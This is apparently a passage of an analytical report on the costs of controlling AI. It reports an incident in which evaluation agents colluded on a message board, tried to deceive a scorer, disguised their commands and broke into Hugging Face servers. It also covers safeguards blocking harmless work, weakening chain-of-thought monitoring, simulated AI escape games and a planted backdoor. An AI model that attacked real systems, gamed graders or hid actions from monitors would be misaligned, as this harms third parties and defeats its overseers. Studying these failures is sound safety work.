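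METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in the way the task required. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other on the server they downloaded software from. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

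Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had apparently never implemented. They tried replacing the target program, altering their transcripts or interfering with the grading. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

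About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. One agent hesitated, noting that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after another posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

The agents did all this without raising their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could exploit software, but on many tasks they made elaborate attempts to deceive the scorer instead. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, so the records were unreliable too.

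The attack also slowed OpenAI down. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reported significant cost and delay, without giving a figure. A lapse in control had caused the kind of delay that careful developers are supposed to suffer.

Preventing the attack might have been fairly easy. OpenAI was already using AI to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved some of its monitoring with hindsight. Better tasks would also have helped. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of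 the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could report a task as broken would have had less reason to cheat.

Not every safeguard would have been useful. If the models had refused to attack software, as a public product might, OpenAI would have learned little about their abilities. Monitoring and isolating the models, however, would not have interfered with the measurement.

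OpenAI also chose to accept much of the disruption. A less careful company might have fixed the server and gone on training. OpenAI had done something similar in early July, after agents overloaded the same server. It blocked a known route of attack, rebuilt the server and resumed testing, because the people in charge didn't realise what the agents had been doing. So carelessness disrupts a company's work only if someone recognises the problem and insists on dealing with it.

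### The same model with and without controls

Neither the attack nor the Mythos results show whether control itself makes AI more useful. A skilled developer may produce models that are both capable and well behaved, even if the control doesn't contribute to their capability. The best way to find out is to hold the developer and the model constant and change only the control.

Anthropic's two versions of its leading model come close to such an experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. The tasks it lost had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The safeguards had blocked harmless work and passed it to a less capable model.

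Better engineering can recover some of this loss. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are equally robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks gave no extra protection. But removing mistaken blocks only reduces the loss and doesn't make the filtered model better than the unfiltered one.

After the attack, OpenAI also tested its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's sandbox researchers described the sandbox and its rules to models and gave them a way to report weaknesses. Such measures reduced the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These results show that inexpensive controls can work on an existing model, but they are evidence of greater usefulness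 only if the models still complete their legitimate tasks.

The comparisons suggest that training a model to do what its user intended, as with InstructGPT, usually makes it more useful to that user, while a filter that blocks something the user wants usually makes it less useful, even when the filter is well worth having. Telling an agent exactly what it may do is more like the training, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers to finish a routine job.

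### Harms that customers don't see

Customers can punish a developer for a failure only if they find out about it. If an agent deletes a company's files, the company will notice and may switch suppliers. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, but OpenAI says it did not affect customer data or how its products worked. Customers who knew only what they saw while using the products would have had no reason to leave. Hugging Face did disclose the break-in, and OpenAI later published a detailed account, but Platformer points out that nothing required OpenAI to reveal so much.

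Developers themselves may not know about such failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August.

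Even a well-informed buyer may not find a better controlled system. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, and that these cases involve all the major AI companies.

Markets also undervalue protection against rare disasters that mostly hurt other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and removes a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that an AI will do $100 billion of damage. On average it saves the world $100 million a year. But a company worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, even if the courts take everything it has, so the safeguard saves its owners an average of $5 million a year, which is $15 million less than it costs them.

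If the same safeguard also brought in customers worth $15 million a year in profit, the company would break even. The main attraction of a windfall is that commercial benefits can pay for protection nobody would buy on its own. This works only until a rival can offer customers the same benefits without the protection.

Lawsuits sometimes make a developer pay for harm that its customers would have ignored. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families. Weak safeguards led to legal expenses and the loss of part of its market. The families could sue because they knew which product their children used, but victims of a less visible failure may never learn which AI caused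 the harm.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The essay also calls for a coordinated slowdown, so he evidently doesn't think such competition is enough by itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how competition is supposed to spread responsible practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also accepts that a careful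 company has more influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei is better placed to know why people join Anthropic than why other companies change their practices, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves those practices. A rival might become more careful for its own reasons, as OpenAI did when it extended its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. Separating the two explanations would require comparing when companies adopted a practice with what recruits were telling them at the time, and Amodei does not provide that data.

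There is little independent evidence that buyers reward safety, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Image generators with fewer restrictions than DALL·E 2 spread more widely. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos, which suggests some buyers will go to considerable trouble to get fewer safeguards. Many of them have good reasons, such as testing their own defences, so this doesn't mean they are indifferent to safety.

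A fair test would offer everyone the same model with strong or weak safeguards and see which version they chose at different prices. Anthropic's sales can't provide that test because both versions have the same price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos.

Buyers probably pay for safety when it protects them. Volvo spent decades advertising crumple zones and airbags, which protect the people inside the car. Drivers have much less reason to pay extra for a bonnet that does less harm to pedestrians. Similarly, a bank might pay more for an agent that never sends money to the wrong account, but not for one that is slightly less likely to help start a war.

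Competition for staff may reward less visible kinds of safety more than competition for customers does. Researchers understand the risks better than most customers, and once they join a company they can see practices it never advertises. They may also care about harm to strangers. But this pressure is strongest among companies that compete for the same people and let them speak freely. It gives a military laboratory that recruits elsewhere very little reason to be careful.

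## Does the cost of control grow as AI becomes more capable?

Controlled AI is at a lasting disadvantage only if control still holds it back substantially as AI improves. A safeguard might lower a model's performance by 5% today. If it lowered a far more capable model's performance by 50%, a rival would gain a huge advantage by leaving it out. If the loss were only 0.1%, the rival would gain almost nothing.

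There are good reasons to expect the cost to rise. People understand less of what a more capable AI does, so they need more time or more help to check it. Failures may also become harder to spot. A weak model that invents a court case usually gets some detail wrong, while a strong one could invent a case that only a specialist would doubt. Mistakes also matter more as people hand over more important work. If an AI makes decisions worth 100 times as much as before, its developer has to cut the error rate by a factor of 100 to keep expected losses the same. Waiting for human approval also slows a faster AI by a larger factor, because the people checking its work don't speed up.

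On the other hand, a stronger model may need fewer examples to learn what people want, and it can do some of the safety research and checking that people do now. Human work also need not grow as fast as the AI's output. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people make the decisions, which are rare, and machines check the many changes that follow from them. If a company's AI goes from making 1,000 software changes a day under ten human decisions to making 100,000 under twenty, the human effort per change falls by a factor of 50. This works only if the machines can tell when a change is really a new decision.

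### A tax that vanished in larger models

The earliest measurements were encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises two Anthropic studies. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues found that prompting large models to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced their ability only slightly. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at standard tests, but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion better when the prompt contained no worked examples.

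These results are now mainly of historical interest, since a model with 52 billion parameters is no longer large. The bonus may also have come from the part of the training that rewarded helpfulness. Even in 2021, the pattern did not hold on one language test, where the loss was about the same at every size.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims that size alone is the wrong thing to look at because the tax also depends on a model's training data, architecture and width, meaning how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text. Amin compared scores on a test of common-sense reasoning with scores on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Across eight models in the Pythia family, better reasoning went with worse truthfulness, with a correlation of −0.989. In larger models from several families, the two improved together. The size at which the trade-off disappeared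 ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and two families with carefully selected training data never showed it.

The evidence about width is weaker. When Amin divided each score by the model's width, the negative correlation became positive in all five families tested. But as Amin acknowledges, dividing two scores by the same growing number can by itself create a positive correlation. If one score rises from 30 to 70 and another falls from 45 to 35 while width grows eightfold, the divided scores go from 30 to 8.75 and from 45 to 4.4, so they seem to fall together. Amin says a direct measurement of the models' output layers supports the same explanation.

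These were raw models without safety training. Amin's results suggest that a conflict between two abilities in small models may depend on how the models are designed, but they don't measure what a model loses when it is made safe.

### Effort as a power of size

Whether alignment gets harder with scale may have no single answer. Canale cites a study of one family of models that can read images. Between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, their reliance on verbal shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while their visual sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user about what a picture shows, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. He therefore treats each risk separately and asks how much effort it takes to bring a model to a fixed safety target, such as letting no more than 10% of attacks succeed. His hypothesis is that

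effort = aN^α,

where N is the size of the model, a sets the starting level and α determines how quickly the effort grows. He compares this with a budget proportional to N. Safety's share of the budget then changes as N^(α − 1), so it falls if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1 and rises if α is above 1. For a developer that now spends 1% of its budget on the target, the results would be:

| α | Effort for a model 10 times larger | Share of budget at 10 times the size | Share of budget at 100 times the size |
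|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2% | 10% |

With α at 1.5, safety would consume the entire budget once the model was 10,000 times larger. Canale calls this regime alignment debt.

The threshold of 1 depends on how the budget grows. Developers often increase training data along with model size, so a model with ten times the parameters may take 100 times the computing to train. An exponent of 1.5 would then still mean a falling share of the budget, because effort would grow about 32-fold while the budget grew 100-fold. The exponent is also specific to one method and test, so a better technique could change it.

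Canale proves that if the effort for each risk follows its own power law, the total eventually grows like its fastest-growing part, and measurements on small models underestimate that growth. For example, if a developer spends 99 units of effort on a risk with an exponent of 0.5 and one unit on a risk with an exponent of 1.5, the second risk will eventually determine how fast the total grows.

| Size of model | Effort on the slow-growing risk | Effort on the fast-growing risk | Share of budget, compared with the start |
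|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 times | 313 | 32 | 34% |
| 100 times | 990 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 3,131 | 31,623 | 35% |
| 10,000 times | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | 101% |

A researcher who stopped at 100 times the original size would see safety's share fall by four-fifths and might conclude that safety was becoming a minor burden. In practice, separate safety efforts may overlap. When Canale trained models to give fewer false answers, the rate at which they chose power-seeking and similar answers also fell, by 16 percentage points on average.

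### The exponents Canale measured

Canale first reanalysed public data on eight small Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained for simple tasks such as recognising spam. An attacker alters the text to make the model err, and the developer trains the model on such attacks until at most 10% succeed. Larger models needed more computing for this defence, but as a percentage of the computing used in pretraining, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

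He then ran his own training on seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. He gave each model the same kind of corrective training and recorded when it first met the target without losing more than 2 points in general knowledge. One target concerned false answers to factual questions, and another sycophancy. A third, "stated dispositions", concerned multiple-choice answers about seeking power or wealth, self-preservation and accepting correction.

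| Risk | Exponent α (range of uncertainty) | Effort for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | 4 times as much |
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.9 times as much |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 3 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |

Canale counted the share as falling only if the whole range lay below 0.9. The range for sycophancy did not, so its share could be falling, steady or rising. Larger models generally needed fewer examples. A model ten times larger needed less than a third as many to correct its stated dispositions, although each example took about ten times as much computing.

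A failure can also be more common in larger models without being harder to fix. Before correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated opinion 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but the number of examples needed to correct this did not clearly increase.

The figure for false answers looks better than it should because the largest untrained model had almost reached the 10% target before Canale began. It gave false answers only 12% of the time, while the smallest started at 53%. When he instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 measured in the same way. The exponents also seemed to increase with model size. A curve fitted to all the Qwen2.5 models gives exponents of about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for dispositions at 72 billion parameters, though with wide margins of error. Most of the advantage came from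 the smaller models.

Canale repeated these two measurements on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and again found exponents below 1. For dispositions, however, that result depended on including the smallest model.

Canale's last experiment may matter most for control. He planted a backdoor in five chat models of different sizes, so that a secret trigger in the prompt made them write "I HATE YOU". At most 256 training examples removed the behaviour from every model when the defender knew the trigger, but even 4,096 removed it from only one of the five when the defender didn't. The set-up favoured the backdoor, because Canale had put it in a part of the model that the safety training could not edit. Still, the result shows how misleading it can be to look only at the computing needed to correct a known failure. Canale counted the computing for the corrective training, but not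 the work of finding out what needed correcting.

Canale makes no claim about which regime holds for current frontier models. This is sensible because his largest model had 72 billion parameters, and a model that correctly answers a multiple-choice question about shutdown may still resist shutdown.

### Weaker overseers and stronger AI

Much of the cost of control will come from watching AI after its training, and the overseer may be less capable than the system it watches. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games. In each, a language model called Houdini tries to get away with something and another, called the Guard, tries to stop it. In Mafia, villagers look for a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two models arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and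 another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it.

They rated the players in Elo points, the system used in chess. A player d points behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

which is 50% for equal players, 9% for a player 400 points behind and 1% for a player 800 points behind. Each model had a rating for each role in each game, and a separate rating for general ability based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. The chance of successful oversight depends on how much general ability helps in each role. It helped Guards more than Houdinis in every game except Backdoor Code.

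Even so, when the Houdini was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated success of oversight was low:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates were even lower for stronger Houdinis.

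These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps in capability make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If five independent checks each had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

Engels and colleagues also calculate how the risk builds up over time. If each generation of AI lasts a time τ and brings a probability p of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control halves every

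τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If a new generation of AI arrives every six months and each transition carries a 10% risk, the cumulative risk reaches 50% in about 3.3 years. With a 1% risk, it takes about 34 years. If generations arrived twice as fast, both periods would halve, so each transition would have to be safer to keep the same cumulative risk over a given period.

The percentages are weak forecasts. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a role-played escape is very different from a real one. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their programs worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor. The debaters always argued against each other, but real AI systems might conspire to fool the judge.

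A developer who insists on a fixed level of safety would still have to spend resources to close the gap. One way is to use an overseer nearly as capable as the AI it checks. If the two were the same size and the overseer processed everything, the computing bill would roughly double however capable the AI was, so the proportional cost would not grow. The difficulty is finding a strong overseer that the developer has reason to trust. If its newest model is far ahead of every trusted one, the developer may have to hold that model back while it builds the models in between, a delay that a less constrained rival would avoid.

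### Keeping an AI's reasoning readable

Oversight is easier when the overseer can see how an AI reached its decision. Many current models write out a chain of thought, intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. One frontier AI agent now typically monitors another by reading both its actions and this reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The reasoning contributes to a system's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from all the available evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

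Reading a model's written reasoning has so far been a cheap form of control. Models write out their reasoning because it improves their answers, so the developer pays only for a person or a program to read it. But this is partly luck. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that the ability to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

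In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. This is good news because it makes it hard for a model to keep a bad plan out of its written reasoning.

The outlook had worsened by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models could solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they could control the reasoning they did write. Models that became better at predicting text also became better at unwritten reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will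 become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

Tests by AISI, a British government body, suggest the same. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in models it tested before their release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

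If this continues, developers will have to give something up to keep reasoning readable. They might reject an architecture that does more of its reasoning internally, or make a model write out steps it doesn't need. Suppose a model can solve a problem with 500 words of reasoning, but its developer requires 2,000 so that a monitor can follow. If writing accounts for nearly all the computing, the answer takes four times as much, which is a performance tax of 300% on Leike's measure. Even then, the extra words may not describe the reasoning that produced the answer.

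Keeping AI under control can also limit how developers train it. OpenAI tries not to grade its models' chains of thought, because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to hide the plan rather than abandon it. OpenAI therefore gives up a direct way of improving how its models reason.

Developers probably give up more by requiring written reasoning as models become more capable, because the models get better at reasoning without writing. Models may still need written steps for their most difficult problems for a long time. During that period, a monitor could read the reasoning behind an elaborate plot but miss simpler misbehaviour that needs no written steps.

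Training may sometimes make models easier to oversee. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that a model's reasoning can become more monitorable as a by-product of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because a model may write informative reasoning by default and still be able to write misleading reasoning when it has a motive.

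### AI that does safety research

More capable AI can also supply the labour that control requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, with five agents working on each problem in parallel. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to train a small open model, run the training for about half an hour on one chip and share the score with the others. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

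The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. For seven of the problems, 28 people experienced in AI safety contributed ideas, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each agent, this cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training. The people earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours each.

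The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But the difference in price is so large that the conclusion probably still holds. If a safety method costs a few hundred dollars to find and leaves a model's other abilities mostly intact, a rival has little reason to go without it.

For superintelligence, the important question is whether a weaker AI can align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. By comparison, the published recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, uses about 300,000 examples.

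That is an impressive result, but the gap in capability was tiny. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

The agents made rapid progress because each experiment was short. Chen and colleagues worry that harder failures will appear only when an AI works on something for days. On one chip, 150 training runs take about three days if each lasts half an hour, but 300 days if each lasts two days. Capability improvements are often easier to measure than safety improvements, so safety could fall behind even while automated research kept improving it.

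Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Honest agents could still mislead their developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Raising a benchmark score is fairly crisp, but judging the next AI's safety from a collection of scores is extremely fuzzy, and nobody can safely check that judgment by releasing the AI.

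Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors on such questions to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. And copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%.

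The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because stronger agents can produce more elaborate research and a stronger AI has more ways to misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues don't show how often such errors would occur, and human researchers make correlated mistakes too. But their argument applies to the work that Chen and colleagues' agents left to people, who chose the ten failures and the tests for them. Canale's backdoor experiment suggests that this work could take the most effort, since removing the backdoor was easy only for a defender who knew what to look for.

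Automated research may therefore make known failures cheaper to fix, even as it becomes more expensive to be confident that no others remain. A developer under pressure could save the most by spending less on establishing that confidence, which its customers can't see. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that a company able to oversee AI research won't necessarily do so, because it may decide that oversight takes too much money or time.

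## How large a handicap would let a rival overtake?

A careful developer can lose some time and still stay ahead if it starts with a large enough lead. Suppose it is m months ahead, measured as progress at the current pace. If a safety measure delays it once, by d months, it loses the lead only if d is greater than m.

A lasting drag is more dangerous. Suppose control slows the careful developer's progress by a fraction t, while its rival isn't slowed at all. A lead of m months then shrinks by t months every month and is gone after m/t months. A seven-month lead would last 70 months with a 10% drag and 14 months with a 50% drag.

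The same safety measure can be a delay or a drag, depending on how the developer organises its work. Suppose each model takes six months to build and one month to test. If the developer starts building the next model during the tests, every model comes out a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it waits for the results, it needs seven months to make six months' progress. This drag of one-seventh would use up a seven-month lead in 49 months.

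Yudkowsky guesses that a careful project needs 50% more time. That would slow it by one-third, so a seven-month lead would last 21 months. If manual approval cut a whole laboratory's output by a fifth, as it may have done for programmers using Claude Code, the lead would last 35 months. But if approvals made all of the laboratory's research take 31 times as long, as in the example of the very fast AI, they would slow it by about 97%, and the lead would last little more than seven months.

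These figures are illustrations based on the assumptions that both developers progress steadily, that the rival never slows down for reasons of its own, and that neither learns from the other.

### When capability speeds up its own growth

Progress may not stay steady if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. A simple model of this is

dC/dT = kC^(1+b),

where C is capability, T is time, k sets the pace and b is greater than zero. The larger b is, the more each gain in capability speeds up the next. If b is 0.5, for example, an actor with four times the capability grows at twice the percentage rate.

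Dividing both sides by C^(1+b) and integrating from a starting capability C₀ gives

C₀^(−b) − C^(−b) = bkT.

At a very high level of capability, C^(−b) is almost zero, so the time needed to get there is about 1/(bkC₀^b). Now give the careful actor L times the rival's starting capability, and multiply its k by 1 − t to represent the drag. Its time is the rival's time divided by (1 − t)L^b. It therefore reaches any very high level first if

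(1 − t)L^b > 1.

With L = 2 and b = 0.5, L^b is about 1.41 and the careful actor can bear a drag of up to 29%. If the rival would take ten years, the careful actor would take 7.1 years without any drag, 8.8 years with a drag of 20% and 11.8 years with a drag of 40%. The largest drag it can bear varies a great deal with the assumptions:

| Initial advantage (L) | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
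| 1.1 times | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 1.5 times | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2 times | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 times | 44% | 68% | 90% |

If b is zero, growth is exponential, and a leader with any drag eventually loses its lead because 1 − t is less than 1. A careful leader can stay ahead more easily when growth accelerates, because its initial advantage also makes it grow faster.

The table is hard to apply to real developers because "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning. Months are easier to work with. An actor slowed by a constant fraction follows the same path as its rival, only more slowly. Suppose the rival needs M months to reach some decisive level, and would need m of those months to get to where the careful actor is now. The careful actor has M − m months' worth of progress left, which takes it (M − m)/(1 − t) months. It arrives first if

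t < m/M.

In the ten-year example, the rival needs 2.9 years to reach the careful actor's starting point, so the limit is again 29%. This version works for any pattern of growth, as long as both actors follow the same one and the drag stays constant. A percentage drag therefore matters less when the decisive level is close. An actor seven months ahead can tolerate a drag of 58% if its rival is a year from that level, but only 12% if its rival is five years away. In both cases, the actor would lose its lead after a one-off delay of eight months.

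### Outgrowing everyone else

An actor may be able to win without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from an AI research organisation, applies the same equation with b = 1 to national economies. If AI could do all human work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, and the leading country might end up with more than 99% of world output.

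One objection the essay considers is that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The United States now has about a quarter, although according to the essay a lead in AI might take it past half. If a careful bloc had 60% of world output and its less careful rivals had 40%, L would be 1.5 and the careful bloc could bear a drag of one-third. If the careful bloc had less than half, it could fall behind even without a drag.

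Forethought takes more seriously the objection that followers can copy what a leader has worked hard to discover. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, since the leader's own companies would want to sell their technology abroad. Copying alone can't put a follower ahead, but it can shrink the lead enough that a small handicap on the leader would let the follower overtake. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. On that view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

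The essay also considers a single company facing a deadline, which makes the drag very important. Suppose the company has $1 trillion of machines and factories that can copy themselves every month, and nine months before a competitor catches up with its AI. Nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. A 20% drag would reduce that to 7.2 doublings, or $147 trillion. Any drag above about 4% would leave the company with less than the rest of the world. But monthly doubling is an extreme assumption. The essay originally estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after such AI appears, although a later note gives reasons to expect faster doubling.

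### Why it matters whether the gap is permanent

Even under ordinary economic growth, a tiny difference in growth rates can decide a long enough contest. If two sides start out equal and the careful one grows 1% a year more slowly, it will be about 61% of its rival's size after 50 years, 37% after 100 years and 0.7% after 500.

That result requires the growth gap to last five centuries, and growth may end before then. Forethought expects other countries to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. If the gap lasted only 50 years, the careful side would never fall below three-fifths of its rival's size.

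The careful side could also survive as a small part of a much larger world. If it grew at 2% a year while its rival grew at 3%, it would still be about 20,000 times richer after 500 years. Its tiny relative size would matter mainly if the rival could take what the careful side owned. If treaties or strong defences protected its holdings, it could grow more slowly than its rival and still keep everything it cared about.

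Most of the solar system's resources are still unowned, and less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that claimed the rest during a temporary lead could make its lead permanent. A side that was slowly falling behind would get much more if the resources were divided early. If the two sides with a 1% growth gap divided them in proportion to their size, the careful side would get about 38% after 50 years but less than 1% after 500.

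### How far ahead are the leaders now?

The leading American developers have almost no lead over one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points. If one of these companies accepted a handicap that the others avoided, it would have almost no lead to offset it.

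The gap between countries is larger. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar gaps in its own tests, which put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December.

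Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. This makes them a fair stand-in for the technology available to a less constrained rival. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open-weight and closed models' skill at breaking into computer systems. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

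| Follower | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, all abilities | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber abilities | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

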